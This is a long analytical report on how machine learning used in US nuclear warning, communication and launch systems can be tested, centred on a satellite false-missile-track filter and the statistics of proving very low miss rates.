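# Testing and monitoring machine learning in nuclear warning sensors, communication links and launch controls

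## The path from warning sensor to launch, and where machine learning is used

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to its nuclear forces. The American system has grown piecemeal since the 1950s. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts over 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, land lines and the radio terminals aboard bombers and submarines. Much of this equipment is old, and the Pentagon is partway through a replacement programme that will take decades.

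Parts of the system are beginning to use machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its most visible use is in sorting real missile tracks from false ones. Anyone installing such software has to show that it works, which is unusually hard here because real attacks are too rare to test against, one bad error could be catastrophic, and governments keep most of the results secret. The United States publishes more about its system than any other nuclear-armed state, but the public picture still comes mainly from handbooks, testimony to Congress and reconstructions by think tanks, while the specifications and test reports stay classified.

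### One warning, link by link

Suppose a country fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. The flight takes less than thirty minutes, and every step below, including the decision whether to launch, has to happen in that time.

The first sensors to detect a launch are the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which pick up the heat of a missile's engines during the boost phase, within minutes of liftoff. Older descriptions also include the Defense Support Program, a satellite constellation that dates from 1970, but the Space Force retired its last two satellites in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). Those satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. An infrared sensor only measures heat, so software and people later in the path have to work out whether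 the heat came from a missile. As the missile coasts through the middle of its flight, large ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it using a different physical principle.

On the ground, software joins separate detections into a track, which it treats as one moving object. A false track is one that is not a real missile or other event of interest. The Space Force's FORGE programme is rebuilding the ground layer for its next generation of infrared satellites. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) notes that such ground systems are growing more complex as they integrate many networks. The software compares the processed data with preset thresholds, such as the strength of a heat signature or the shape of a trajectory, and raises an alert when the data exceed them. In American practice, at least two independent sensor systems must also detect the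 threat before an alert goes out, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

In the assessment stage, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the sensor feeds, and decision-support software calculates each object's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target. Operators then judge whether the alert is genuine. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present arrangement as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking and people interpreting. As Saltini and colleagues point out, time is so short that pre-configured software does a lot of the calculation and flags what is urgent. Software therefore shapes the interpretation too, because operators mostly check a picture it has already produced. They must also decide whether a real launch is an attack, which no sensor measures.

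If the alert stands, it goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Senior officials there review the data, look for other sources that confirm or contradict it, and confer with the President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence, supplies the options, and software in the command centres can lay out those options and their consequences.

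A launch order goes out as an emergency action message, which carries authenticated instructions to nuclear crews. Pre-programmed software can compose this message very quickly, but only after a person has made the decision. The message then travels by several routes, including radio, satellite and, for submerged submarines, very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites around the world. The submarine broadcast is one-way, so testers cannot rely on a reply from the submarine to confirm that the message arrived. If an attack destroyed the ground stations, Navy E-6B aircraft could relay the order.

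The crew that receives the message authenticates it by checking its codes to confirm that it came from the proper authority. The crew then acts on it through the launch controls. If the command posts on the ground are out of action, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft can send launch commands to land-based ICBMs through the Airborne Launch Control System.

### Fixed rules and learned models

The thresholds in the warning software are fixed rules. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe rules-based AI as "if-then" reasoning that people craft by hand, and they give aircraft autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power plants as examples. A warning rule might raise an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and moves on a ballistic path. In the most common form of machine learning, engineers instead collect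 examples with known answers, such as past launches and past false tracks, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The output is probabilistic. A model might give a track a score of 0.97, and somebody still has to choose the score above which the track counts as a missile.

Both kinds of software can fail abruptly in conditions their makers did not foresee, which Hruby and Miller call brittle failure. A rules-based program can fail when it meets a condition nobody wrote a rule for, and a learned model can fail on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data engineers trained and tested it on. A tester can read a program's rules and list the cases they cover, but can't do this with a neural network, the most common kind of learned model today, because it holds only a very large set of numbers.

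Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning relies on rule-based AI, and that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They discuss this preference under the heading of determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output. That term seems slightly wrong, because a neural network whose weights are fixed after training can also be deterministic. But engineers can't read the reason for the network's output, so a correct answer on one track is only weak evidence that it will answer correctly on a slightly different one.

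Engineers check any such component in two ways. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real task. If a specification calls for a filter that keeps 99 per cent of the real missile tracks in a test library, verification means running the library and counting. Validation means finding out whether the library resembles the launches that an adversary would actually make, which is hard because real events are scarce. Hruby and Miller observe that recordings exist of the heat signatures of ballistic missile launches, but that engineers may have to simulate newer or less tested missiles using physical models of rocket combustion. There are few data of any kind on failures of the warning system itself. Where engineers use simulations to fill these gaps, they must validate the simulations too.

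Larger systems are harder to test. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current modelling or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole enterprise during a real crisis, and exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. Most testing therefore has to proceed component by component, even though components that work well individually can still fail when combined.

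Two kinds of error matter throughout. A miss is a real event that the system discards or fails to report. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. A false track can cause a false alarm, but so can a true one, as when a foreign test missile is tracked correctly but mistaken for an attack. Reliability is a different measure, the probability that a component does its job for a stated period under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a radio terminal may have decades of good peacetime service but no record under the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear detonation, which can disable electronics and which the Pentagon requires NC3 to withstand.

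### Always and never

American planners hold the whole chain to two requirements: nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. According to Hays, the first is officially called positive control and the second negative control. A related term, nuclear surety, refers to the safety, security and control measures that keep a weapon from being used by accident or without authority.

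In a test of "always", testers present the system with a valid order or a realistic launch, under the worst conditions they can arrange, and count the failures to respond. In a test of "never", they present other inputs and look for any response. Neither result is worth much without the other, because a radio with a dead battery would pass every "never" test and a launcher that fired on any signal would pass every "always" test. Testing "never" is also the larger job, because testers can list the valid orders but not everything else the system might encounter, including noise, failing parts, garbled messages, forgeries and honest mistakes by tired people.

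When two sensors are combined, a rule that reduces false alarms increases missed launches, and vice versa. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each misses a real launch with probability m = 0.01 and gives a false alarm on a harmless event with probability f = 0.001 (invented figures). If an alert requires both sensors to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to f², or one in a million, but the chance of a miss rises to 1 − (1 − m)², or about 2 per cent. If either sensor is enough, the chance of a miss falls to m², or one in ten thousand, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 1 − (1 − f)², or about 2 in a thousand. The American two-sensor rule is roughly the first kind, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses and waiting time. These calculations assume independence, and a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together,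 would undo most of the gain.

The same trade-off recurs down the chain. Strict authentication keeps out forged orders, but it may also reject a genuine order that static has damaged. The airborne launch system removes a single point of failure, which serves the "always" requirement, but it also creates another place from which a launch command can come. Adding safeguards does not automatically help. Hays warns that the complexity of layered fail-safes, authentication steps and automated signalling can itself raise the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch under the stress of a crisis.

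A learned model classifies a track as a missile when its score passes a set threshold. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. The base rate of nuclear attack, meaning the share of all cases that are real attacks, is very close to zero, so a model that rejected every track would be almost perfectly accurate but would never detect an attack. A test report has to give the two error rates separately, along with the threshold at which they were measured.

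### Where the public record shows machine learning

There is more evidence of machine learning near the sensors than near the launch controls. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a filter for false missile tracks for the Space Force. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner list it as a use of machine learning. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would fuse sensor data on space and missile threats and issue alerts with confidence scores (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Agahi proposes two other uses, which are comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures and searching sensor readings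 for the odd patterns that a faulty instrument produces.

Much of what has been published beyond this point is inference. Saltini and colleagues say they had to piece together their account because much of the system is classified. They judge it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and they cite the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency. As they describe it, that work consists of research tasks and evaluating models in the nuclear domain, which is some way from use in a working warning or launch system. They also expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, though they note that its manufacturer does not mention AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), by contrast, write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning,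 intelligence analysis and office work, although some progress continues, for instance in NC3 cybersecurity.

Nuclear and conventional uses are hard to separate because most NC3 systems serve conventional missions too. A sensor-fusion tool that the Pentagon buys for ordinary missile defence may therefore end up supplying data for nuclear warning, even though it was tested for the less demanding task.

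No public evidence shows that machine learning is used in the launch controls or in how crews authenticate orders, but the secrecy around these systems means the lack of evidence proves little. An absence of machine learning there would be consistent with the policy statement in the 2025 defence authorisation act that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a launch decision. The Air Force is replacing the airborne launch system, and the published descriptions of the replacement do not mention machine learning.

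Machine learning uses are easier to find near the path of the launch order than on it. Predictive maintenance uses past data to estimate when a part is about to fail, so that technicians can replace it first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists it, along with planning, as an area where AI could improve nuclear surety and efficiency. Mishra and Reiner count predictive maintenance and real-time monitoring among the current support roles of narrow AI, but they don't tie these roles to a particular launch system. A maintenance model sends no launch commands, but it can still do harm on the "always" side if technicians trust it enough to drop inspections and it then misses a failing part. Network monitoring software, which looks for unusual traffic that might indicate a fault or an intrusion, is also close to the path of the order but not part of it.

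| Link in the chain | Machine learning on the public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars | Checks for faulty sensor readings (Agahi) | Proposed |
| Ground processing into tracks | Filter for false missile tracks (Agahi) | In development in 2024 |
| Assessment by operators | Pathfinder data fusion (Mishra and Reiner); newer fusion software with scored alerts (Peck) | Pathfinder fielded; newer software proposed |
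| Conference with leaders | Aids that suggest courses of action (Saltini and colleagues) | Proposed |
| Transmission of the order | AI for NC3 cybersecurity (Scharre and Depp); AI for more reliable communication (Hruby and Miller) | Cybersecurity in development; the rest proposed |
| Authentication by crews | None | Unknown |
| Launch controls | None in the controls; predictive maintenance nearby (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*) | Controls unknown; maintenance proposed |

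Much less information is available about the other nuclear-armed states, and it covers the structure of their systems better than the software. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network from the Cold War that links hundreds of nodes. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around. Saltini and colleagues think this lets China deploy new technology faster, but that is not evidence that it has put machine learning into nuclear warning. India and Pakistan keep smaller, more centralised structures close to their political capitals, where a single failure could matter more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the United States, France, the United Kingdom and China as having pledged human control over the final decision to launch. These pledges cover only that decision, so they allow any amount of machine learning in the sensors, tracks and assessments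 that inform it, and outsiders have no way to check how much there is.

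## Machine learning that filters false missile tracks

Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks is the best-documented use of machine learning in American missile warning, although the documentation consists of a few press releases and trade articles. The filter, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, began in 2022 as an entry in "Fight Tonight", a competition that Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, runs for its own staff. Anita McCorvey, whose team maintains in-service warning satellite systems, proposed the idea. It won $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), and the Space Force expected to accept the filter into service by March 2025.

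The filter is meant to handle the volume of potential missile events. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The Space Force uses "false alarm" loosely to mean false tracks, which operators normally dismiss before anyone reports an attack. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the satellites pick up explosions, fires and plane crashes, among other things. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. The load will therefore probably grow.

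### From detection to score

According to the U.S. Space Force, a SBIRS payload has two infrared sensors, one that scans the Earth continuously and one that stares at chosen regions and revisits them quickly. The satellite does some processing on board, then sends both the events it detected and the raw data to the ground. The filter works on data from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above roughly the same part of the Earth, according to Reim in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*.

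On the ground, software joins these detections into tracks. A rising missile shows up as a spot of heat that appears suddenly, speeds up and disappears when the engine stops, while a forest fire stays in place. The software can also create false tracks by joining two unrelated flickers that happen to line up.

The filter then turns each track into a list of numbers. Sodders mentions dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, and Stengel adds shape. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop has published the full list. Some of these numbers are estimates. A single infrared satellite measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, so the software needs either a second satellite or an assumption about how missiles fly to work out altitude. If an object flies in an unfamiliar way, the classifier's inputs can therefore be wrong as well as unusual.

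The classifier is a learned model that uses these numbers to score how likely the track is to be real. Its developers used operational logs of past real and false tracks. A threshold on the score determines how the track reaches the operator. All of this has to happen in real time. McCorvey said that data that arrive too late are worthless, so a test has to measure the filter's speed as well as count its errors.

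The Space Force planned to add the filter without changing the existing processing software, so the filter can set a track aside but can't recover a missile that the earlier software never joined into a track. It can add misses by setting aside a real missile's track, but it can't directly prevent any. The case for it therefore depends on operators making good use of the time it saves.

### The proof of concept

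Sodders and Kane report the same trial in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. It covered more than 100,000 real and false tracks and showed that the filter could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events.

This result is good but hard to interpret, because neither account gives the number of real events in the sample. If the sample had the everyday mix of one real event to 1,200 false ones, it contained only about 83 real events, or fifteen months' worth. Even if the filter missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. The developers may well have added real events from older logs, which would make the result stronger.

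It also matters whether these tracks were in the model's training data. Engineers normally keep test examples apart from training examples, because a model can do well on cases it has in effect memorised. Splitting the tracks at random is not enough, because a fire that burns for a week could produce hundreds of similar tracks, and some would end up in each set. Splitting by date is fairer, with the model trained on one year and tested on the next. The published accounts don't explain how the team made the split.

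The team's choice of threshold is also unexplained. If the engineers set it just below the lowest-scoring real track after seeing all the scores, the trial could not have produced a miss, and its only finding is the 80 per cent figure. If they fixed the threshold beforehand, the absence of misses is evidence about how well the filter keeps real tracks.

### What the 80 per cent means for an operator

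Bayes' rule gives the chance that a track is real once the filter has let it through. It needs the base rate r, the share of real tracks that pass the filter (s) and the share of false tracks that pass it (q):

P(real | passed) = s × r / (s × r + q × (1 − r))

In the trial, the filter passed every real event and 20 per cent of false ones. If there is one real event for every 1,200 false ones, the filter would pass 240 false events for each real one. Real events would make up about 0.08 per cent of all events before filtering and about 0.4 per cent of those the filter passes.

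A month's 6,500 tracks contain about 5 real ones and 6,495 false ones. The filter passes the 5 real tracks and about 1,300 false ones. The operations floor now receives fewer than two tracks an hour instead of nine, which saves a lot of work, but only about one in 240 of those tracks is real. To give a passed track an even chance of being real, the filter would have to remove about 99.9 per cent of false tracks without losing a real one.

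The filter passes every real track and a fifth of the false ones, so it improves the odds that a track is real fivefold, from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 240. That improvement is a property of the filter, but the starting odds depend on how many missiles are being fired and how many fires and other heat sources the satellites see. The publicly available figures on this disagree.

In 2016 Kerri Mellor, an Air Force colonel, said the satellites usually recorded more than 300 missile events and more than 10,000 "events of interest" a year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That is about 25 missile events a month, and a base rate nearer 3 per cent. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reports a much larger number from General James Dickinson of US Space Command, who said the military had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Dickinson left his post in January 2024,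 so the count covers less than two years and averages more than 450 launches a month.

Neither number fits easily with five real events a month. The speakers may have counted different things, particularly for short-range missiles, or the filter's figures may come from logs older than the war. The number of real events matters a great deal to the operator. If 450 of the 6,500 monthly tracks were real, the same filter would raise the share of real tracks from 7 per cent to 27 per cent. A test report should therefore give the filter's error rates and the assumed base rate separately.

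The base rate also affects what a model's score means. Developers with few real examples often train a model on equal numbers of real and false cases. A score of 0.97 from such a model means a 97 per cent chance that a track is real only if half of all tracks are real. If there is one real track for every 1,200 false ones, the same score means a chance of about 2.6 per cent. Software that shows operators the score has to correct it for the actual base rate first.

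### Where to set the threshold

The trial gives only one point on the trade-off between losing real tracks and keeping false ones. The table below assumes 6,500 tracks a month and one real event for every 1,200 false ones. The first two rows use the official figures, and the other three use invented error rates to show how the rest of the trade-off might look.

| Setting | False tracks removed | Real tracks lost | False tracks left per month | Chance that a remaining track is real | Real tracks lost per year |
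|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 6,495 | 0.08% | 0 |
| Official trial result | 80% | 0% | 1,299 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Higher threshold (invented) | 95% | 1% | 325 | 1.6% | 0.65 |
| Higher still (invented) | 99% | 5% | 65 | 7% | 3 |
| Very high (invented) | 99.9% | 20% | 6 | 40% | 13 |

Moving from the second row to the third would cut the operators' remaining workload by three-quarters, but it would also discard one real track about every eighteen months. That would be an excellent trade for an email filter but probably isn't a good one for missile warning, even though most real tracks come from test launches and regional wars and have nothing to do with a nuclear attack.

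One standard way to choose a threshold is to compare how bad the two errors are. Suppose missing a real launch is a million times worse than making an operator look at a false track. The operator should then see every track whose chance of being real is above one in a million. This requires a model whose probabilities are accurate at one in a million, and a sample of 100,000 tracks is too small to test that.

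The best threshold also changes with events. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so a track with a given score is more likely to be real. Under the cost rule, operators would then lower the threshold, and they would see more false tracks when a false alarm is most dangerous. Testers would have to examine the normal and crisis thresholds and the procedure for switching between them.

### Removing a doubtful track or only flagging it

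The official and contractor accounts differ on what happens to a track that scores below the threshold. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators", and Kane compares the idea to a spam filter. Both descriptions suggest that operators would not see the doubtful tracks. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track as unlikely to be a missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. The accounts might be compatible, since a spam filter keeps a junk folder and the display could similarly put doubtful tracks on a second list. Nobody has published a description that settles whether operators would see these tracks.

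If the filter removes a real missile's track, the missile stays missing from the infrared picture. Ground radars may detect it later, but because of the two-sensor rule, losing the infrared track could delay the alert even when a radar has a good track. SBIRS also sends down its raw data, so analysts could probably find the launch afterwards, but too late for warning.

If the filter only flags doubtful tracks, a real missile is missed only when both the filter and the operator make an error. That is safer if the operator checks the flagged tracks. Suppose the filter flags 80 per cent of false tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real ones (the second figure is invented). The operator would then receive about 5,200 flagged tracks a month, with a real one among them about every eighteen months, or one in roughly 96,000. Few people could check that many tracks carefully for long, and if they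 did, the filter would save them little work.

Testers can evaluate a filter that removes tracks by running the software alone and counting the real tracks it loses. If the filter flags tracks instead, they have to put operators in front of the display and measure what the operators overlook. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* is a public example of a test with operators. Its researchers built a dashboard for infrared satellite data that combined a probabilistic classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a track with historical ones, and evaluated it with six Space Force satellite operators. Six people are too few to measure rare oversights, but the published accounts of the Northrop filter describe no operator trial.

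### What past logs leave out

A test set drawn from past logs contains no examples of a new type of missile, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle one. New missiles are dimmer, faster-burning and harder to see, according to Colonel Brian Denaro, a Space Force programme head quoted in CBS News' *Space Force early warning satellite launched into orbit atop ULA Atlas 5*. An engine that burns out sooner gives fewer detections, which makes the estimates of speed and altitude worse, and a dimmer engine is harder to tell from the background. Both effects make the filter more likely to classify a real track as false.

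Stengel proposes adding each new weapon to the training data as countries develop it. This works only after someone has recorded or simulated the weapon. Until then, errors are likely to cluster. A filter with an average miss rate of 1 per cent could miss every missile of one new type, because it would receive much the same features from each.

The Pentagon has faced this gap before. Its independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviewed a 2019 test of SBIRS with upgraded ground software. The upgrade performed well but missed the thresholds for some measures, according to DOT&E's *FY19 Air Force Programs*. The Air Force also could not emulate some emerging threats, which DOT&E expected would make it harder to judge how SBIRS would perform against realistic ones. The detailed results are classified. A learned filter needs good examples of such threats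 for both training and testing.

Mass launches are scarce in the logs too. Missile launches are typically single events, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, although the numbers have grown since Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in January 2020. SBIRS gave warning of hundreds of missiles launched at Israel in 2024, according to Lockheed Martin's *First next gen geo based missile warning satellite successfully completes environmental testing* (2025). Those attacks give developers useful data, but they were regional, and no country has launched hundreds of ICBMs at once. When many missiles rise close together, the software can easily join detections from different missiles into one track. That track may have impossible speeds or sudden turns, and a filter trained on single launches may score it as false.

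Weather and sunlight mostly cause the opposite error, making a false track look like a missile. The infrared background changes with cloud, season and the angle of the sun, and fifteen months of logs would cover each season only once or twice. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle. False tracks that look this much like missiles matter most, and a log of 100,000 ordinary tracks may not contain any.

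The sensors and software behind the logs are also changing. McCorvey's team maintained both SBIRS and the older Defense Support Program satellites, and Albon reported that the last of the older satellites are now gone. The 2019 upgrade changed how the ground software suppresses background clutter to detect dimmer targets. After a change like that, the same forest fire can produce a different track, or none, so engineers have to retest a filter whenever the sensors or software feeding it change, including after it enters service.

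Testers have some ways to fill these gaps. In a 2016 test of earlier SBIRS ground software, they combined real events with simulated sensor data and playbacks of recorded events, while the old ground system kept running alongside, according to DOT&E's *FY16 Air Force Programs*. A 2004 Pentagon test report, *Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) High*, describes a tool then in development called Simulation Over Recorded Data, which testers wanted partly to simulate large missile attacks. Its name suggests that it adds simulated missiles to recordings from real sensors. That would be a good way to test a learned filter, because the simulated missiles would appear among real clouds and fires.

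The competition that funded the filter also funded Project Paladin, a plan to put into orbit small payloads that recreate scenarios for the actual sensors. Kane describes it mainly as a training aid, but it would also let people test the path from sensor to operator instead of the software alone.

All of these methods depend on someone correctly anticipating what the missile will be like. If one simulator supplies both the training data and the test data, the model can also pass the test by learning the simulator's quirks. Using separately built simulators for training and testing reduces this risk, though the teams that build them may still rely on the same intelligence about the missile.

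### Whether the filter entered service

No public record shows that the Space Force accepted the filter. The official target was the second quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2025, and Northrop was aiming for delivery early that year. Neither Northrop nor the Space Force has announced delivery, acceptance, delay or cancellation. The Space Force does publicise some decisions of this kind. For example, Space Systems Command announced operational acceptance of new mobile ground stations for SBIRS in April 2025.

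This silence is only weak evidence that the project failed. A $5.4 million addition to existing software could have entered service as a routine update. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the mobile ground stations but none for the filter or for FORGE. DOT&E chooses which programmes to oversee based on their cost, interest in Congress and the Pentagon, or military importance, so it may never review a small upgrade.

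The Space Force did accept different software in the same year. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado took the second delivery of FORGE, the new ground system for infrared warning satellites, according to Space Operations Command. The first delivery, in April 2024, provided the underlying platform, and the second added the software that processes the sensor data. Another company, SciTec, developed that software, whereas Northrop designed its filter for the existing SBIRS ground stations. The acceptance announcements from Space Systems Command, Space Operations Command and SciTec do not mention the filter.

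The Space Force could still move the filter into FORGE, though no public source reports that it has. FORGE hosts separate processing applications, supports the SBIRS satellites and can take in software from outside the programme, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*.

FORGE has its own machine learning. Matt McHugh, an executive at SciTec (2025), said that the new software uses "AI/ML throughout the stack", along with new image processing and signal detection, and that the system can now detect more and stealthier threats sooner. He gave no error rates, and the Space Force announcements mention better accuracy without figures. Greater sensitivity should reduce misses, but by Stengel's reasoning it also produces more false tracks for a later stage to sort out. By October 2026 FORGE was also taking in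 data from a new geosynchronous sensor (Griffith, 2026, *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*). The 80 per cent result came from logs of the older system, so if the Space Force moves the filter to FORGE, the filter will need a new trial on FORGE's tracks.

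## How much a test can show about very rare failures

A filter that keeps every real missile track in a trial may still lose some in service, because the trial may have been too short to include one it would lose. Testers can calculate how much room a clean result leaves. Suppose the filter misses each real track with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result on one track gives no clue to the result on the next. The chance of getting through n real tracks without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter with a high miss rate would rarely manage this, so testers rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

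(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, and the true rate could be far lower, or zero.

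### What the filter's clean result allows

Northrop Grumman's filter produced no misses in its trial. Here n is the number of real tracks among the 100,000 or more, which is unpublished. The strength of the trial's evidence about rare misses depends heavily on n, as the table shows.

| Assumed mix of tracks | Real tracks in 100,000 | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One real event to 1,200 false (Sodders) | 83 | 3.6%, or 1 in 28 |
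| 3% real, from the Air Force's 2016 annual figures | 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 7% real, from the launch count after Russia invaded Ukraine | 7,000 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300 |
| Half real, a balanced test set (invented) | 50,000 | 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000 |

All four rows fit the published result, although the bounds differ by a factor of 600. The Space Force could resolve this uncertainty by releasing one number. The estimate of an 80 per cent cut in false tracks is much more precise, because almost any plausible mix includes tens of thousands of false tracks. If those tracks were independent, the sampling error would be well under one percentage point.

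The Space Force has not published a required miss rate for the filter. To show that it misses no more than 1 real track in 10,000, for example, testers would need about 30,000 real tracks without a miss, or about 47,000 with a single miss. Collecting 30,000 would take more than 450 years at the rate of about 65 real events a year that the official figures imply. It would take less than six years at the wartime rate of 450 launches a month, but many of those launches probably came from one war and a few types of missile.

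### Why more testing does not solve the problem

Engineers in other fields have faced this difficulty too. In 1993, Butler and Finelli worked through it for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and they named the arming of nuclear warheads among the applications that worried them. They considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

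A developer might instead fix faults as they appear, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers had cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that are easy to find show up early, and the rest appear more and more rarely. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

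Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests, because testers cannot assume that separately written programs fail independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and the majority wins, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, provided their failures were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the next more likely. Testers could measure shared failures directly, but these have to be as rare as failures of the whole system, so measuring them would take as long as testing the whole system.

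Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To expect a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing without failure, the observer must already have expected roughly a million before the test.

These arguments also apply to nuclear warning and launch systems, but there the main obstacle is that testers lack realistic inputs for which they know the right answer. Computing time matters less because real inputs are rare. Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years is for a system that handles ten inputs a second, such as a flight control computer, and they concede that a slow system is easier to test. If real inputs arrive once a month and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the same target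 takes about 16 days. A filter handles about five real missiles a month, and a launch control might never receive a genuine order.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reached a similar view. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging each answer now mattered more. They also denied ever setting a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000, although other writers had credited them with one. What a test can show depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

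### Simulated launches

A simulator can produce as many missile launches as testers want, but the rule of three then bounds the miss rate on simulated launches. To carry the result over to real ones, suppose each real launch has a simulated counterpart. Whenever the filter misses a real launch, it either misses the counterpart too or it keeps the counterpart and the simulation was misleading. After N simulated launches without a miss, therefore,

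real miss rate ≤ 3/N + d

where d is the share of real launches that the filter would miss although it keeps their simulated counterparts. With three million clean simulated launches, 3/N is one in a million. If d is 1 per cent, the bound on the real miss rate is still about 1 per cent, and running another three million would barely change it.

The only direct way to measure d is to simulate launches that sensors have already recorded and compare the filter's results on the simulated and real data. With 83 recorded launches and no disagreements, d could still be as high as 3.6 per cent by the rule of three. Simulation therefore can't make up for the shortage of real launches if counting disagreements is the only evidence that d is small. Engineers can also argue from physics that d is smaller, for example by showing that the simulated heat of a rocket engine stays within a known error of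 measurements and that the filter's score hardly changes over that range. This argument is reasonable for a familiar missile but much weaker for one that only the country that built it has seen fly.

Adding simulated missiles to real recordings, as Pentagon testers planned to do for the SBIRS satellites, reduces d but leaves the error in the simulated missiles. Making a thousand altered copies of each of 83 recorded tracks gives 83,000 trials, but if none of the 83 came from a certain type of missile, the copies probably won't resemble that type's tracks either.

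Simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If a system misses a single believable simulated launch, its developers have something to investigate, however imperfect the simulator is.

### Tests aimed at hard cases

Testers can also get more from a limited number of trials by concentrating on launches the filter is likely to miss. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. A count of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that shows up every five years.

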